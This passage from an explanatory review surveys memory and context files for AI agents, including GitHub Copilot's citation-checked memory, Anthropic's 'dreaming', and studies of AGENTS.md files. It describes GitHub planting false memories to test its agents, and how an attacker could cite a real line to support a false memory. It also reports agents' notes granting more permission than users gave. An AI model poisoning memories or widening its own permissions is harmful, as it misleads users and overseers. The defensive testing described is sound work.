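| "Use APA for this report" | Write an unrelated report | Treat it as a one-off |
| A restaurant is open tonight | Rely on this next month | Check a source |
| "Make it like last time" | Several past items fit | Ask the user |

When it was unclear whether something should become a lasting memory, the rules favoured the more cautious choice. The rationale was that a wrong memory can affect many later tasks, while the user can see an unnecessary question and deal with it. Under these rules, the customer's request to leave a parcel with the neighbour while she was away would count as a one-off request.

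On 70 test items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 81% of the time when its prompt gave only short definitions of the four actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63% with the same prompt, and 86% when the prompt included five rules for choosing. With every prompt tested, all four models were better at recognizing when to check a source than when to ask the user. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because only 12 items called for asking the user.

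Scores fell when the models had to call a tool instead of naming a choice. Sonnet dropped to 53%, and Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, dropped from 63% to 16%. Gemma saved the information to memory in 41 of the 70 cases and never asked the user anything. The prompts for the two versions also differed in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole drop. But a model that can name the right choice may still save a passing remark as a permanent fact when it has to act through tools, as real agents do.

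The invented scenarios also make the task look easier than it is. Always choosing the most common answer for a scenario's category would score 80%. Li, Yao and Zheng therefore tested four small models on 36 further items from real conversations. None of the models scored above 58%, the accuracy of treating every item as a one-off.

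## Evidence from deployed coding agents

A coding agent can often check a stored fact by opening a file, which is much quicker than asking a customer to confirm an address. Companies that run these agents can also see whether programmers accept the work, so they can measure how memory affects real tasks.

### How Copilot stores and checks a fact

GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, runs several coding agents under the name Copilot, including one that writes code, one that reviews proposed changes and one that works in a programmer's terminal. GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (January 2026) describes a memory that these three share. Each stored fact belongs to one repository, a project's files and their history.

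GitHub's example begins with a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes and someone reviews before merging them into the project. An experienced developer sets a version number to v2.1.4 in three files. The number identifies the current version of the project's API, the set of commands that other programs use to communicate with it. The reviewing agent infers that the three numbers have to match and calls a tool that saves this item:

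| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | API version synchronization |
| Fact | The version must match in the client program, the server and the documentation |
| Citations | Line 12 of the client's constants file, line 8 of the server's routes file, line 37 of the API reference |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection or cause subtle bugs |

At the start of each session, software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt. Suppose a newcomer asks the coding agent to raise the version number in the client program. The prompt includes an instruction to open the three lines that the memory cites before using it. If the lines support the memory, the agent updates all three files and saves the memory again, which renews its date. If the documentation no longer gives a version number, the agent should save a corrected memory that leaves out the documentation. GitHub set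 memories to expire after 28 days unless an agent renews them.

This memory is fairly durable because it records that the version numbers must match but not what they are, so it stays true when v2.1.4 becomes v2.2.0. The citations are more fragile, because a new line near the top of a file changes the line numbers of everything below it.

The check also has limits. The cited lines can show that three numbers agree, but not that they must agree or that a fourth file now also contains the version. Wang and colleagues' revoked key was a similar case, where the relevant change was somewhere the agent had no reason to look. The model could also ignore the instruction to check.

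GitHub considered a background service that would merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and remove outdated memories, but decided that it would be complicated and expensive, and that agents would still have to reconcile memories with the code when they read them. Checking a citation takes a few file reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. A check this quick is worth making even when a mistake would do only minor damage.

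Choosing memories by date is a cruder part of the design. If a project publishes a major release once a year, a memory about the release procedure will probably expire eleven months before anyone needs it. GitHub said it planned to add a search tool and a way to prioritize some memories.

### False memories and A/B tests

GitHub tested this checking by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited lines that were irrelevant or did not exist. It reports that the agents consistently checked the citations, noticed the contradictions and saved corrected versions. The post doesn't give the number of cases. These false memories were also fairly easy to catch because the cited lines didn't support them. A careful attacker would cite a real line that appeared to support the false claim. Only people with permission to change a repository can cause Copilot to save memories about it,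 which limits who could try this.

In another test, agents built a store of memories by working through a project's old tasks. GitHub deliberately included a large share of memories from work that developers had abandoned. With this store, the reviewing agent's precision (presumably the share of its comments that were right) rose by 3%, and its recall (presumably the share of problems it found) rose by 4%.

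GitHub then ran A/B tests, in which some real users' agents had memory and others' did not.

| Agent | Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Pull requests merged | 83% | 90% |
| Code review | Positive feedback on comments | 75% | 77% |

The share of the coding agent's pull requests that developers did not merge fell from 17% to 10%, which is a substantial gain. GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both differences, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

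The post gives no sample sizes, but the p-values imply a minimum. If the two groups are equal in size and the results are independent, each group needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(4.42/d)²

observations, where p is the average rate, d is the difference and 4.42 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to a p-value of 0.00001. That gives about 930 pull requests per group for the coding agent and 18,000 rated comments per group for code review. The tests were therefore probably far larger than most experiments on agent memory.

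More importantly, GitHub reports no group that received memories without the instruction to check them. The gain could have come from the stored facts, from checking them, or from reading the cited files, which are likely to be relevant. GitHub also doesn't say how it divided users between the groups or how long the tests ran.

### Changes since January

GitHub first made the memory opt-in, then turned it on by default for individual subscribers. In *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, GitHub promised that "stale or inaccurate context is never used", but checking a few cited lines cannot guarantee this.

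GitHub's later documentation describes a less strict version of the 28-day rule. Copilot deletes an item after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart whenever an agent successfully checks and uses the item. Copilot can also learn facts from pull requests that developers closed without merging. These facts may describe code that never became part of the project, so the check has to keep them from misleading an agent.

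By May 2026 Copilot could also store personal preferences, such as how a user likes pull requests to be structured. When an agent asks permission to save an item, it must now state whether the item will be a private preference or a fact visible to everyone who contributes to the repository (GitHub, 2026). Preferences are harder to check because no line of code can confirm them. Copilot may store a quotation from the user as the citation, and the agent then uses its "best judgment" about whether the preference still applies. The quotation preserves the user's wording, which matters because Liang and colleagues found that agents' notes usually granted more permission than the user had given.

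### Memory in Claude Code, OpenClaw and CheetahClaws

Gu compared three agents built around models of similar ability. These agents decide what to trust in other ways. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps such as Slack, and Gu's CheetahClaws is a research system.

| Agent | What it stores | How it decides what to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Text files, including notes it writes itself | Infers trust from how often and when items are used |
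| OpenClaw | Conversation history, searched with embeddings | Infers trust in the same way |
| CheetahClaws | Structured entries | Gives each entry a confidence value and a recency value |
| Copilot | Facts with citations | Has the agent read the cited lines |

CheetahClaws uses its two values to rank search results and settle conflicts. This lets a developer see why one memory was chosen over another, but something still has to set the confidence value and lower it when the code changes. Inferring a memory's trustworthiness from its use can favour outdated memories, as with Gu's data-loader note.

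Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of stored text in Claude Code. People write instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and the model writes "auto memory" from users' corrections and preferences. Auto memory might record a build command or something the model learned while fixing a bug. Anthropic says the model treats both as context, so it may not follow either. To block an action reliably, a developer has to use a hook, which is ordinary code that runs before the agent uses a tool.

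### Dreaming

Anthropic offers the kind of background curation that GitHub avoided. It calls the process "dreaming" and announced it at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Dreaming is part of Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's infrastructure.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and reorganises the memories. The process can find mistakes several agents have made, working methods they have converged on, and preferences a team shares. Developers can let it update the store automatically or review each change first.

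This could find lessons that can't be seen in any single session, but it is also a form of consolidation, and repeated consolidation made agents' lessons worse in the experiments on ARC-AGI puzzles. Agents can also converge on a bad method. In a conference programme, Anthropic says that dreaming "verifies and enriches" memory, but it doesn't explain what the process checks memories against. The service does make mistakes easier to undo. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session produced each memory, and a way to restore earlier versions.

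The published evidence for dreaming is thin. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes legal software. It doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate, which must have been at most about 17%, since a rate can't exceed 100%. Anthropic attributes part of the benefit to remembering workarounds for particular file types, the kind of specific fact that helped agents in other experiments.

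### Do context files help?

Many projects give coding agents a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of every session. The file might list build commands, describe the folders and set style rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found one or both files in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

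Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these context files help. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories had no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written one. Four agents, running Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, tried each task once with each kind of file and once with none. An agent succeeded if its code passed the tests.

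| Context file, compared with none | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

(The paper's text gives 19% as the most that developers' files added to the cost, but the published costs show that it is the average. For GPT-5.2 the increase was 42%.)

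None of the changes in success is statistically significant, though files written by developers did significantly better than those written by models (p = 0.038). The first version of the paper, from February 2026, was more negative, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarised it as finding that context files tend to reduce success. The revised results don't support that, but they don't rule out a useful gain either. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6.

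The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models on three Python repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried every task three times with no context, three times with the full context file in its prompt, and three times with a set of pages it could open when needed. After a few failed runs, 288 remained.

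| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Neither agent's success depended measurably on the context, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. Khatri calculates that even a true difference of 30 points would have shown up only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. An agent also passed most tasks either every time or never, so those tasks were too easy or too hard for context to matter.

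### Savings in time

Context files can save time even if they don't make the code more correct. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without each project's own file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 17%. Median total tokens, most of which were input, hardly changed.

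Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct, and an agent can also finish faster by doing less checking. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that files leave success unchanged. Their finding on cost is harder to reconcile with the 20% increase that Gloaguen and colleagues found, though Lulla and colleagues used only small changes and selected files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose.

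Khatri found a plausible source of savings in a project whose file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.4 times and finished about 23% sooner. An agent without the warning can learn how long the tests take only by running them. But the evidence comes from only five tasks, and Khatri looked for the explanation after seeing the results.

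### Specific facts and general advice

Copilot's memory and context files may have had different results because they contain different kinds of information. An agent asked to change a version number in one file has no obvious reason to open the documentation, so the API memory gives it information it would probably miss. But the agent could learn what is in a description of the folders by listing them.

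*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case of missing information. The researchers invented four software libraries and asked models to update code from one version to the next. Without the rules for the new version or access to any files, the models completed the task in none of 154 attempts. With the rules and the code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. This agrees with Mishra and Mishra's results for facts that an agent can't get any other way, but such facts are less common in a real repository that the agent can search.

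Khatri examined several near misses among the failed tasks and concluded that they came from poor design or faulty reasoning, which no fact in the context file would have fixed. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it instead wrote code that retried after a failure.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, seem to challenge the idea that the content of rule files matters. They gave Claude Code different rule files on 58 tasks that it could solve only some of the time. It solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either expert rules or files picked at random from GitHub. Every kind of rule file they tried beat the run without rules, but no single comparison was statistically significant, and all of them used that same run as the baseline. When they repeated the run without rules in their next experiment, the agent solved 60.3%, which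 removes most of the apparent gain.

None of those files was about the projects being tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about specific facts, but it does hint at which general advice helps. Removing the rule "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered success by 20 points, while removing some positive instructions, such as to follow the code style, raised it. The experiment covered only 18 rules and 35 tasks, so this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

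### Checked and unchecked memories

Copilot's agents check a memory before using it, while a context file normally reaches the model as an instruction. This difference matters when the file is out of date, as many probably are. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal et al., 2026) found that developers at 27 companies never modified 73.8% of the files they had added to configure AI tools.

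In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose context file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's print command for messages while the code used a logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. Across both agents, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file.

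Claude Code mentioned the problem in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Mohammadi and colleagues had found the same preference in all 39 trials where a written standard conflicted with the code.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the file and the code reach the model. Claude Code tells the model to follow the file exactly, but presents the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions to give existing code precedence over documentation, 91.4% of choices followed the code, and every run passed the tests.

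That sentence suits projects where the file is older than the code, as it was in all 40 projects. If a team writes down a new convention before changing the code, it would make the agent copy the old convention. Copilot's check is similarly biased towards the existing code.

Outdated content can't explain all of the disappointing results, though. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote their context files from the current version of each repository, and the files still didn't help. Checking memories is a good defence against harmful ones, but there is little evidence that it makes accurate ones more useful.

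### Merge decisions and test results

GitHub counted merged pull requests, while the studies of context files mostly counted passed tests. In the API example, an agent that forgets to update the documentation may still pass every test, because tests rarely check documentation. But a reviewer who notices the old version number could refuse to merge the change. A memory that prevents this mistake would raise the merge rate without changing the test results.

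Without the added sentence, 86.4% of Claude Code's choices in Xu and Wu's study followed the outdated file and clashed with the surrounding code, yet all 80 of its runs passed the tests. Conventions are a large part of what context files contain, so a study that measures only test results could miss much of the files' benefit.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied code quality in open-source projects that had started using coding agents. In projects whose first AI tool was an agent, a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 53% if the project had no configuration files for AI and by 27% if it had some. The smaller increase is consistent with the files having a benefit that tests don't detect, but the projects with files were also more popular and may have had stricter reviewers or used better models. Some may have added the files after they started using agents.

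Merge rates also have a weakness, because a reviewer may accept familiar-looking code that contains a bug. The different measures probably best explain the conflicting results, together with the small size of the context-file studies, which could easily have missed a gain of a few points. GitHub could test this by giving another group of agents the same memories without the instruction to check them, then running hidden tests on every group's pull requests as well as counting merges.
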